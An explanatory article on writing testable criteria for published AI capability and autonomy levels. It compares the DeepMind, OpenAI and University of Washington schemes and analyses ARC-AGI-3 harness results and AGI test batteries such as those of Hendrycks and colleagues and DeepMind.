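# Testing whether an AI system has reached a published level of autonomy or general intelligence

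## What the published levels say and what they leave unsaid

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, meaning thinking rather than physical work. Published definitions differ on which people the system has to match, on which tasks, and how well. Partly for that reason, companies and researchers have moved from a single threshold to level schemes, which are published sequences of named stages of AI capability, generality or autonomy. The obvious precedent is the car industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car drives itself) and gave engineers and regulators a common vocabulary.

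To find out whether a system has reached a particular level, a tester needs a criterion that states what the system must do and under what conditions, written so that the system can fail it. The criterion requires a choice of tasks, a group of people to compare the system with (the reference class), a pass mark, and somebody with the authority to rule on the result. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a group at the University of Washington have each published or circulated a set of levels, and each set lacks some of these parts.

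### Capability, generality, autonomy and benchmarks

Capability is what a system can do, and how well, when given a task. Generality is the range of tasks on which it is capable. Deep Blue, the 1990s chess computer, was extremely capable at chess but had no generality.

Autonomy is distinct from capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which designers build an agent to operate without its user's involvement. (An agent here is an AI system that acts within an environment, such as a web browser or file system, rather than only answering questions.) A very capable agent therefore has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper also describes the reverse case, a program that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised.

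A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. OSWorld, for instance, consists of 369 real computer tasks in common web and desktop applications. The usual result is a success rate, the share of attempts that a system completes correctly. That rate is evidence of capability at those 369 tasks, and of generality only to the extent that they represent the wider range of tasks somebody cares about. It cannot establish how autonomous a system is because, as Feng and colleagues point out, a developer can change how often an agent stops to ask permission without changing its skills.

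### Google DeepMind's performance bands

In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme called Levels of AGI. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), the published version, begins by reviewing nine earlier definitions of AGI. One of them, which Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised, describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The paper, which Legg co-wrote, criticises this definition for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

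"Levels of AGI" classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and it is divided into five bands, with a Level 0 below them for technology that involves no AI, such as calculators. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and it has only two categories, narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) and general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

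| Band | Required performance | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none |
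| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

The fourth band was "Virtuoso" in the first version, and older articles still use that name. The authors think the second band, "Competent AGI", comes closest to what most people had meant by AGI. A system reaches this band if it performs at the "50th percentile of skilled adults" or better on "most cognitive tasks".

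The paper only partly specifies which people a system should be compared with. For each task, the reference class is adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system writes better than 60% of fluent adults but better than only 20% of journalists. It would be Competent at writing against the first group and Emerging against the second, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between them. Emerging, the lowest band, has no percentile threshold. It starts at an "unskilled human" and the next band starts at the median skilled adult, so it covers everyone from novices to practitioners just below the median.

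"Levels of AGI" leaves open what set of tasks makes up generality, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. Its wording on the proportion varies. The definition requires "most" tasks, the discussion of testing refers to passing "the majority" of a benchmark, and a few lines later the paper's guess is "a very high percentage", though probably short of 100. A system that reaches the median on 70 of 100 tasks is a Competent AGI under a majority rule but not under a 90% rule. The paper gives the 90% rule as an example of the kind it hesitates to adopt.

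A percentile also doesn't determine a success rate, because it ranks a system against people. A system can outrank most skilled adults on average and still fail one attempt in five. Morris and colleagues criticized an earlier proposal that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, arguing that a model that writes code or does mathematics is not yet good enough if it isn't reliably correct. Yet their own bands include no figure for reliability. They also leave undecided whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They acknowledge that performance depends on the user as well as the system. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert on what it can produce, but suspect that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users don't know how to write the prompts that produce its best results.

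"Levels of AGI" calls for a "living benchmark" but doesn't supply one, on the grounds that the job is too complex and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. It argues that nobody can list every task a general intelligence could do, so the benchmark should include a procedure for generating new tasks and agreeing on them. The benchmark would cover language, mathematical and spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity, and metacognition, which includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It would also include open-ended tasks that resemble things people value in life, even where these are harder to score. If a system passed most of the tasks, including ones that testers had newly added, it would be reasonable to treat it as general, on the assumption that any undiscovered failures would be too odd to matter.

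*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes the 2023 levels as a first step and finds that existing benchmarks still neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor provide robust comparisons with human performance. The lack of robust human comparisons is the bigger problem for the bands, because a system can't be given a percentile until people have been tested too.

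Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate six-step scale: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent, which they describe as "fully autonomous AI". Greater capability "unlocks" the higher steps, but people may choose a lower one for safety, for pleasure or to learn. They give example uses for each step, such as summarising documents for the consultant, but no test for whether a system has reached it.

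### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presented its own ladder to employees at a staff meeting in July 2024, and the public learned of it from the press. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* relied on a company spokesperson; Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

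1. Chatbots, which have conversational language.
2. Reasoners, with "human-level problem-solving".
3. Agents, "systems that can take actions".
4. Innovators, which can "aid in invention".
5. Organizations, which can do an organisation's work.

Executives told staff that the company was at the first level and close to the second. Bloomberg reported that the company's senior leaders had drawn up the levels and considered them a work in progress.

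The spokesperson's account is stricter than the document. It describes a Reasoner as a system that does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools, and an Agent as one that can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf. A program that books one train ticket takes actions, so it meets the document's description of the third level but not the spokesperson's. Even the stricter wording is too vague to test against, because it doesn't specify the field of the doctorate, the problems, or the share of them that the system must get right. The fifth level is vaguer still, since "organisation" covers both a corner shop and a tax authority.

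The five levels also may not form a single progression. The first two concern skill, the third acting over time, the fourth a kind of result, and the fifth a scale of operation. AlphaFold arguably meets the wording of the fourth level, given how much biologists have gained from it, but it cannot hold a conversation, as the first level requires.

Goldman (2024) noted in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that AGI is not on the list, and she could not tell whether the company would claim it at the fourth level, the fifth, or a later one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed content with that. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said in a January 2025 interview that for each of the five levels, one could find people who would call it AGI, and that he hoped the levels would give a more specific grounding than a yes-or-no question. Axios doubted that they would, because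 "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI. The objection seems right for the wording as reported, though OpenAI could have a fuller internal version.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang, at the University of Washington, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role while the agent works: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the level is a design choice, they change only the level, keeping the model, its tools and the computer it runs on the same. At each level, they ask the agent for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

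At Level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research and calls on the agent to suggest search terms or summarise a page. At Level 2, the user is a collaborator who edits the agent's plan, splits the work with it and can take over at any moment. At Level 3, the user is a consultant who comments and requests changes but can no longer take over. The agent might ask what sort of report the user would like. At Level 4, the user is an approver who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval, so the agent picks the report's format and asks the user to approve it. At Level 5, the user is an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

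These descriptions are the most concrete in the three schemes, and they need no reference class because they don't compare the agent with anyone. A Level 4 agent involves its user only when it reaches "a failure or high-risk state" or needs approval for an action. Someone has to decide which states are high-risk, and the paper lists the detection of consequential actions among its open questions. It names example systems for each level, but bases these placements on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025. For a proper test, it sketches an assisted evaluation, which looks for the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a pass mark *T*, but it doesn't set *T*.

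"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" goes further than the other two frameworks on who decides an agent's level. It proposes that a third party, perhaps a government institute or a nonprofit, issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of its behaviour, and the third party would run private tests. A certificate would lapse whenever the agent's model, tools or working environment changed, because a new tool can alter when an agent asks for help.

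### The same number on different ladders

Set side by side, the schemes use the same numbers and many of the same words for different things.

| Level | Morris and colleagues, performance | Morris and colleagues, autonomy | OpenAI | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | AI as a tool | Chatbots | User as operator |
| 2 | Competent | AI as a consultant | Reasoners | User as collaborator |
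| 3 | Expert | AI as a collaborator | Agents | User as consultant |
| 4 | Exceptional | AI as an expert | Innovators | User as approver |
| 5 | Superhuman | AI as an agent | Organizations | User as observer |

"Consultant" describes the machine in one column and the human in another. "Agent" is the third level for OpenAI and the top of the autonomy scale for Google DeepMind. Journalists have also misread the levels. Axios reported that neither company's levels referred to autonomy, although Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind devote a table to it.

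The highest levels on the two autonomy scales also differ in substance. Morris and colleagues mark theirs "not yet unlocked" and expect it to need an Exceptional AGI or better, since they assume that a fully autonomous system acts as people want without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. Feng and colleagues require that the user have no means of involvement except an off-switch, so they could already list two Level 5 research systems in mid-2025. Whether "Level 5" agents already exist therefore depends on whether the term implies competence or only the absence of a supervisor.

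### Who needs a criterion

A buyer learns little from the word "agent" on a product page. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process. They also cite a user study in which some people misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent. Regulators risk setting a threshold in the wrong place. Some companies' safety frameworks test whether a system can complete a risky task, such as earning its own revenue, entirely by itself, but Feng and colleagues object that a system that fails alone but succeeds after one click of approval is about as risky. The problem is clearest in contracts. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and left OpenAI's own board to determine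 when the company had attained it. AGI was defined as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", with no list of that work and no pass mark. The clause lasted for years and appeared to end on 27 April 2026, according to Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

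## Writing a criterion that a system can fail

According to Morris and colleagues, a tester can show that a system has not reached one of their levels by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. This is hard in practice because the levels allow a system to fail some tasks, so a developer can answer any list of failures by saying that they fall within the allowance. To settle the argument, someone has to decide before the test how much failure is allowed, which system takes the test, which tasks it faces, whose performance it has to match, what score counts as a match, under what conditions the test runs, and how long the result remains valid.

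A criterion can be easy to check but still poor. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1,000,000 within several months. Anyone could verify the result from a bank statement, but Morris and colleagues object that the test is narrow and that a system aiming only at profit may create risks.

### The seven choices

The system under test needs a precise description because a product name can cover several things. "GPT-6 Astra", the flagship model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, can mean the trained model, the model at a particular setting for how long it reasons, or the model inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. If the criterion doesn't specify which, one system can get credit for another's results. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives an example.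 Around the time of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed proof concerning a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build, but only weak evidence about Astra.

If the criterion doesn't say who picks the tasks and who sees them beforehand, a developer can train for them, even by accident. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks for general intelligence, thinks this happened with its earlier puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) while reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned the code. *Measuring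 Progress Toward AGI* recommends secret tasks, an independent audit, and a mixture of formats, since the quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines.

The choice of reference class can greatly change how hard a criterion is to meet. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Most adults in such a sample can't draft a contract or debug a program, so a system can outperform the median adult at either task and still be worse than nearly everyone who does it regularly.

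The pass mark is the choice most easily abused after the test, because if nobody has written it down, people can treat any impressive score as a pass or any shortfall as a failure. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, avoided this by naming ten tasks and saying that completing eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. A pass mark must also include how reliably the system has to do a task, which a percentile doesn't provide.

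An aggregation rule turns the separate results into one verdict, for instance by averaging them, counting passes or taking the worst. Without one, a developer can hide a complete failure in one area by averaging the results.

Test conditions include the instructions, tools, time, money and number of attempts. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates two sets of results on the same ARC Prize benchmark because competition entries run offline on one graphics processor for nine hours, while commercial models run with no such limits. Vague conditions also let a tester re-run a test under different conditions until the score improves. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticize this as "benchmaxxing" in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Written conditions help only if the tester keeps to them. ARC Prize's testing policy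 caps each run on its main test set at $10,000, yet the cheapest of the twelve runs in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* cost over $17,000.

Finally, a verdict needs an expiry date. Feng and colleagues' proposed certificate would lapse when a developer changed the agent, but tests also become outdated. ARC Prize sends its "semi-private" tasks to the companies whose models it tests. It expects some leakage over time despite agreements not to keep the data, and plans a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. A failing result can also become outdated without a new model. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

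### "Competent AGI", rewritten

Morris and colleagues define Competent AGI as performing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. The example below shows one way to turn that definition into a criterion. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

- System: a named version of the model, at a reasoning setting on public sale, in the harness that its developer supplies to all customers.
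- Tasks: 200 non-physical tasks, 20 in each of ten areas, with learning new skills as one of the areas. An independent body writes them and keeps them secret.
- Reference class: for each task, 50 adults who have the skill it requires.
- Pass mark: the system passes a task if its average score over five attempts is at least the median score of the 50 people.
- Aggregation rule: the system must pass at least 160 of the 200 tasks.
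- Conditions: people and system have the same instructions, time limit and tools. The tools include no AI, and nobody helps.
- Lapse: the verdict lapses when the developer changes the model or the harness, and after twelve months in any case.

Suppose a system passes 18 of the 20 tasks in each of nine areas, but only 6 of the 20 in learning new skills. Its total is 168 passes, eight more than it needs to count as a Competent AGI. The table changes one choice at a time and keeps the others fixed. All the results are invented.

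| Choice changed | New version | Tasks passed | Competent AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The criterion above | 168 | Yes |
| System | The harness's memory features are off | 131 | No |
| Tasks | Projects lasting several days replace 40 short tasks | 142 | No |
| Reference class | People who do the task for a living | 118 | No |
| Reference class | Representative adults with upper secondary education | 187 | Yes |
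| Pass mark | At least the median on all five attempts | 124 | No |
| Aggregation rule | 180 of 200 tasks | 168 | No |
| Aggregation rule | 160 tasks, and at least 10 in every area | 168 | No |
| Conditions | People may use AI tools | 74 | No |
| Lapse | The developer has since updated the harness | Not retested | No current verdict |

The direction of each change matters more than the invented totals. A stricter rule can only turn a pass into a fail, and a looser rule can only turn a fail into a pass. Comparing the system with a cross-section of adults would almost never fail a system that had already matched skilled adults, but it could pass one that hadn't. Changing the tasks or the harness can change the result in either direction.

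Testers can change the aggregation rule without running the test again. The same 168 passes meet the criterion under one rule but not under two others, so anyone who sees the results before choosing the rule can pick one that gives the verdict they want. Publishing the results for each task reduces this problem, because critics can then apply their own rule.

The row on AI tools is harder to settle. If people may use the system under test, many of them will match it, and the criterion becomes a test of whether the system beats a person who can use it. But if all AI tools are banned, the comparison may not reflect how anyone actually works. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which they would rather compare with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology than with one who has none. They conclude that the answer may depend on the task.

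### The model or the system?

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its newest benchmark, and published two headline scores on the day the model launched. The same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. That difference of 37 percentage points is about twice the effect of changing the harness in the invented example.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. Each is played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out what these actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win. ARC Prize bans words, numbers and cultural symbols from the games because it wants to test how efficiently the player learns rather than what it already knows.

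The score depends on how many actions a system takes that affect the game, so time spent thinking doesn't lower it. If people need *h* actions to finish a level and the system needs *a*, the system earns (*h*/*a*)² of the credit for that level, capped slightly above full marks for systems that need fewer actions than people. A system that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25%. ARC Prize stops a system at five times the human count, when it could earn at most 4%. Later levels carry more weight than earlier ones, and the final score is the average over all the games. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games or outperformed 62.7% of people.

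The human figure *h* leaves out people who got stuck. Ten members of the public tried each game, and *h* is the median number of actions among those who finished the level (if an even number finished, the higher of the two middle values). *ARC-AGI-3* states that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of its ten players completed it, so the claim doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, and Astra's scores come from the semi-private games. ARC Prize has described the public games as easier than the private ones in its paper and as harder than the semi-private ones in its later testing policy, so it isn't clear whether the average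 tester would score higher or lower on the semi-private games. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, even Astra's lower score could be better than the average tester's while falling well short of the benchmark's "human baseline".

#### What each harness allows

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model sees the game and carries forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compact long conversations instead of cutting them off.

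OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI turned on the two features that address these problems, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

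ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort in both harnesses, with these scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW points out that Astra with reasoning set to "none" scored 34 percentage points higher in the Provider Adapter than Astra at maximum effort did in the Standard harness. The adapter's 99.9% also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098 for the 62.7%. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, and both headlines give the best of six results, so the gap between 98.6% and 99.9% may well be noise, but the gap between the two harnesses is far too large to be. With any pass mark between 63% and 96%, the verdict would depend entirely on the harness.

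#### Which figure to report

The argument for using Astra's 62.7% is that it can be fairly compared with Sol's 7.8%, since both results come from the Standard harness. The improvement is huge. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did so. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness's minimal conditions.

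This reflects a concern about whether the intelligence comes from the system or from its developers. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that scores obtained with a harness tailored to the games mostly measure the skill of the people who built it.

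That objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter. Preserving a model's reasoning and compacting its conversations are general features that contain no strategy for the games, and OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says that any developer can call the features it uses. Both seem partly right, because any customer can use the features, but only with OpenAI's models. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning gives it a handicap that they didn't have.

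The adapter result seems the better evidence for a level claim, because a level claim is about what a system can do as people will actually use it. The Standard result is better for comparing developers' models. It also shows how much Astra depends on memory that it doesn't manage through its own visible notes, which the higher adapter figure doesn't show. Reporting both with clear labels, as ARC Prize now does, takes little effort, but a criterion has to name one of them in advance.

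#### Testing the whole system

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* supports testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools and modules. Outsiders may be unable to isolate the model, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not separate cleanly. Even if they could, testing the model alone would show little about how the system performs when people use it with its tools. The paper adds that the human brain is also modular, yet no one insists on testing its modules separately.

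The paper also concedes that if intelligence belongs to the whole system, a model becomes more intelligent whenever somebody builds a better harness around it, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system has to answer unaided, but tests search if the system can use the internet. The paper leaves such cases to be decided test by test, but requires at least that the people in the comparison have the same tools as the system.

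By that standard, some ARC-AGI-3 results don't compare humans and AI under the same conditions. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built a maze solver, a combat solver and a program that predicted patrol movements. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

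A workable rule for what counts as part of the system under test would combine the two positions, allowing every component that the developer supplies to ordinary customers and excluding anything built with knowledge of the test. This would allow OpenAI's memory features and exclude the Duke harness. Some cases would still be unclear, such as a general-purpose harness that its maker improved by watching it fail at the public games.

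#### Why saturation doesn't settle it

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize accepts that Astra surpassed human parity by this measure, but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI" and notes that it warned at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

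This position is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with some of ARC Prize's earlier statements. ARC Prize had written that AGI would arrive with a system that "matches the learning efficiency of humans". When it released the human results in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it declared that AGI did not yet exist and that "This dataset is the receipt." If a low score was evidence that AGI had not arrived, a high score must be some evidence that it has, though weaker evidence. The definition covers any skill that a person can learn, so a system fails it by learning even one kind of puzzle much less efficiently than people do. Learning those puzzles as well as people do shows only that the system meets the definition for one kind of skill among many.

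ARC Prize describes the gap between AI and human intelligence as a moving target that requires new versions of the benchmark as systems improve, and it is already considering how to test open-ended innovation. Releasing new versions is a good way to keep finding weaknesses, but it is incomplete as a criterion for a level because there is no set number of versions a system has to pass.

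## Testing a system against people, ability by ability

ARC-AGI-3 measures one kind of learning, but a general intelligence has to manage many kinds of task. Long before AI systems existed, psychologists addressed the same problem in people with the battery, a set of short tests that each target one ability, such as recalling a list of words or rotating a shape in the mind. Two groups of researchers have adapted the idea to AI. One has scored two OpenAI models, and the other, at Google DeepMind, has set out a stricter procedure and illustrated it with hypothetical results.

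### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. The definition leaves out physical skill. It also excludes economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

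To decide which skills to test, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which co-author Kevin McGrew helped develop. The theory comes mainly from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Suppose people who can repeat long strings of digits can usually repeat long strings of letters too, but are no better than anyone else at spotting hidden shapes. The digit and letter tests then probably draw on a shared ability that the shape test doesn't need. More than a century of such studies has produced a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Some psychologists criticize the theory, but nearly all major clinical intelligence tests now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

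Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each one 10% of an "AGI Score", where 100% means AGI. They scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025, running GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
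| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
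| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The general knowledge domain, for example, has five parts (common sense, science, social science, history and culture) worth 2 points each. For common sense, the system must exceed 85% on a benchmark about everyday physical situations and 80% on one about everyday moral judgements, with search tools switched off and no partial credit. For science, it takes the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American school students sit for university credit. A top grade of 5 in one subject earns 1 point, and a 5 in two subjects earns both points. A third 5 adds nothing, because the aim is to detect appreciable rather than complete knowledge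 of science. Extra skill earns no extra points in the other domains either, so GPT-5 can't make up for a missing ability by being superhuman at mathematics.

Other parts of the battery are looser. To test knowledge of popular culture, for example, the tester might play the opening of *White Christmas* and ask for the next word. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their work as a collection of task specifications that anyone can apply, and they expect different people to arrive at different scores. They usually treat a good result on an existing dataset as necessary but insufficient, and they advise rephrasing questions to catch systems that have memorised the answers. Testers can also swap in better tests as they appear, which should keep the battery up to date. However, a developer and a critic could both apply the battery in good faith and disagree about the total, and a criterion ought to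 prevent that kind of dispute.

The pass mark is also higher than the definition suggests. A score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the battery, rather than someone with a college degree. Few graduates could earn top grades in two sciences, two social sciences and two kinds of history, solve calculus problems and keep a beat. The score tables cover two models but no people, so it isn't clear how a typical graduate would score. If a typical graduate scored 80%, a system at 85% would arguably meet the informal definition.

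### Where the 57% comes from

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Of those points, 12 come from handling images and sound: 6 from auditory processing, 4 from visual processing, and 2 from the working-memory tests that use pictures or mix media. Another 17 come from reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and the remaining point comes from culture.

The battery's design gives sight and hearing a large share of the score. Visual and auditory processing are worth 20 points, and working memory for images, sounds and combinations of media another 8, so a system that handles only text can't score above 72%. A blind graduate would lose most or all of the 10 points for visual processing, but people would still consider that person generally intelligent. In a footnote, DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* suggests that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.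 The weights within domains are also debatable. For example, planning is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

GPT-5's zeros are more informative than its total score. It earned nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Besides recalling the address, the tasks include summarising the end of a novel draft the user shared the day before and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. GPT-5 earned 0 of 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, or confident false statements. One example question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the right response is that he never fought there. GPT-5 also earned nothing for adaptation, which testers measure with a card-sorting game whose rule the player must infer from feedback.

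Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and so be badly impaired by a form of "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. They accept that other weightings would be reasonable. In October 2025, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, partly because of hallucinations and the difficulty of continual learning. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the 57% is a 2025 baseline and not an estimate of what current models can do.

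### Google DeepMind's percentiles

DeepMind's researchers count the Hendrycks battery among the existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with people. Their paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, inhibiting impulses and switching between ideas). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the basic eight.

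The two lists are the same length, but their entries only partly match. DeepMind has no separate faculty for mathematics and counts general knowledge as part of memory. It lists social cognition as a faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skill over several domains and test the recognition of emotions in faces, for example, under vision. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, but DeepMind's researchers would report it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The choice of entries affects which strengths stand out, so GPT-5 would probably look less impressive on a list without a full row for mathematics.

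The protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad suite of private, independently audited tasks covering each faculty. The tasks vary in difficulty because some that are easy for people are hard for AI systems.
2. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample from the paper's reference class, adults with at least an upper secondary education. DeepMind's researchers want to sample widely, but also want a comparison that is relevant to real-world situations, which call for knowledge that people usually acquire through schooling and by adulthood.
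3. They work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentiles make up its cognitive profile.

The third stage requires a single score for each faculty. Testers could simply combine the results of that faculty's tasks, but DeepMind's researchers suggest that item response theory might be more robust. This method uses the pattern of passes and failures to estimate each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together.

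The profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* use hypothetical systems and hypothetical human scores. One system scores below the human median on some faculties, another scores above the median on all ten, and a third outperforms everyone in the sample on all ten. The profiles show what a result would look like but provide no evidence about any real model.

The paper describes a system above the median on every faculty as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This understates the achievement, because the half that does worse at memory isn't the same half that does worse at attention. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (0.5^10) would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real proportion would be higher, but most people would still be below the median on at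 least one faculty.

DeepMind's researchers set the top of their scale at the 99th percentile. They considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, which would be a somewhat stronger test, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. ARC Prize had a related problem when it used the second-best human player as the baseline for ARC-AGI-3. One unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. Because credit for each level was capped, someone who did poorly on one level finished below 100% even after easily beating the baseline on all the others. ARC Prize replaced the baseline with one less sensitive to outliers.

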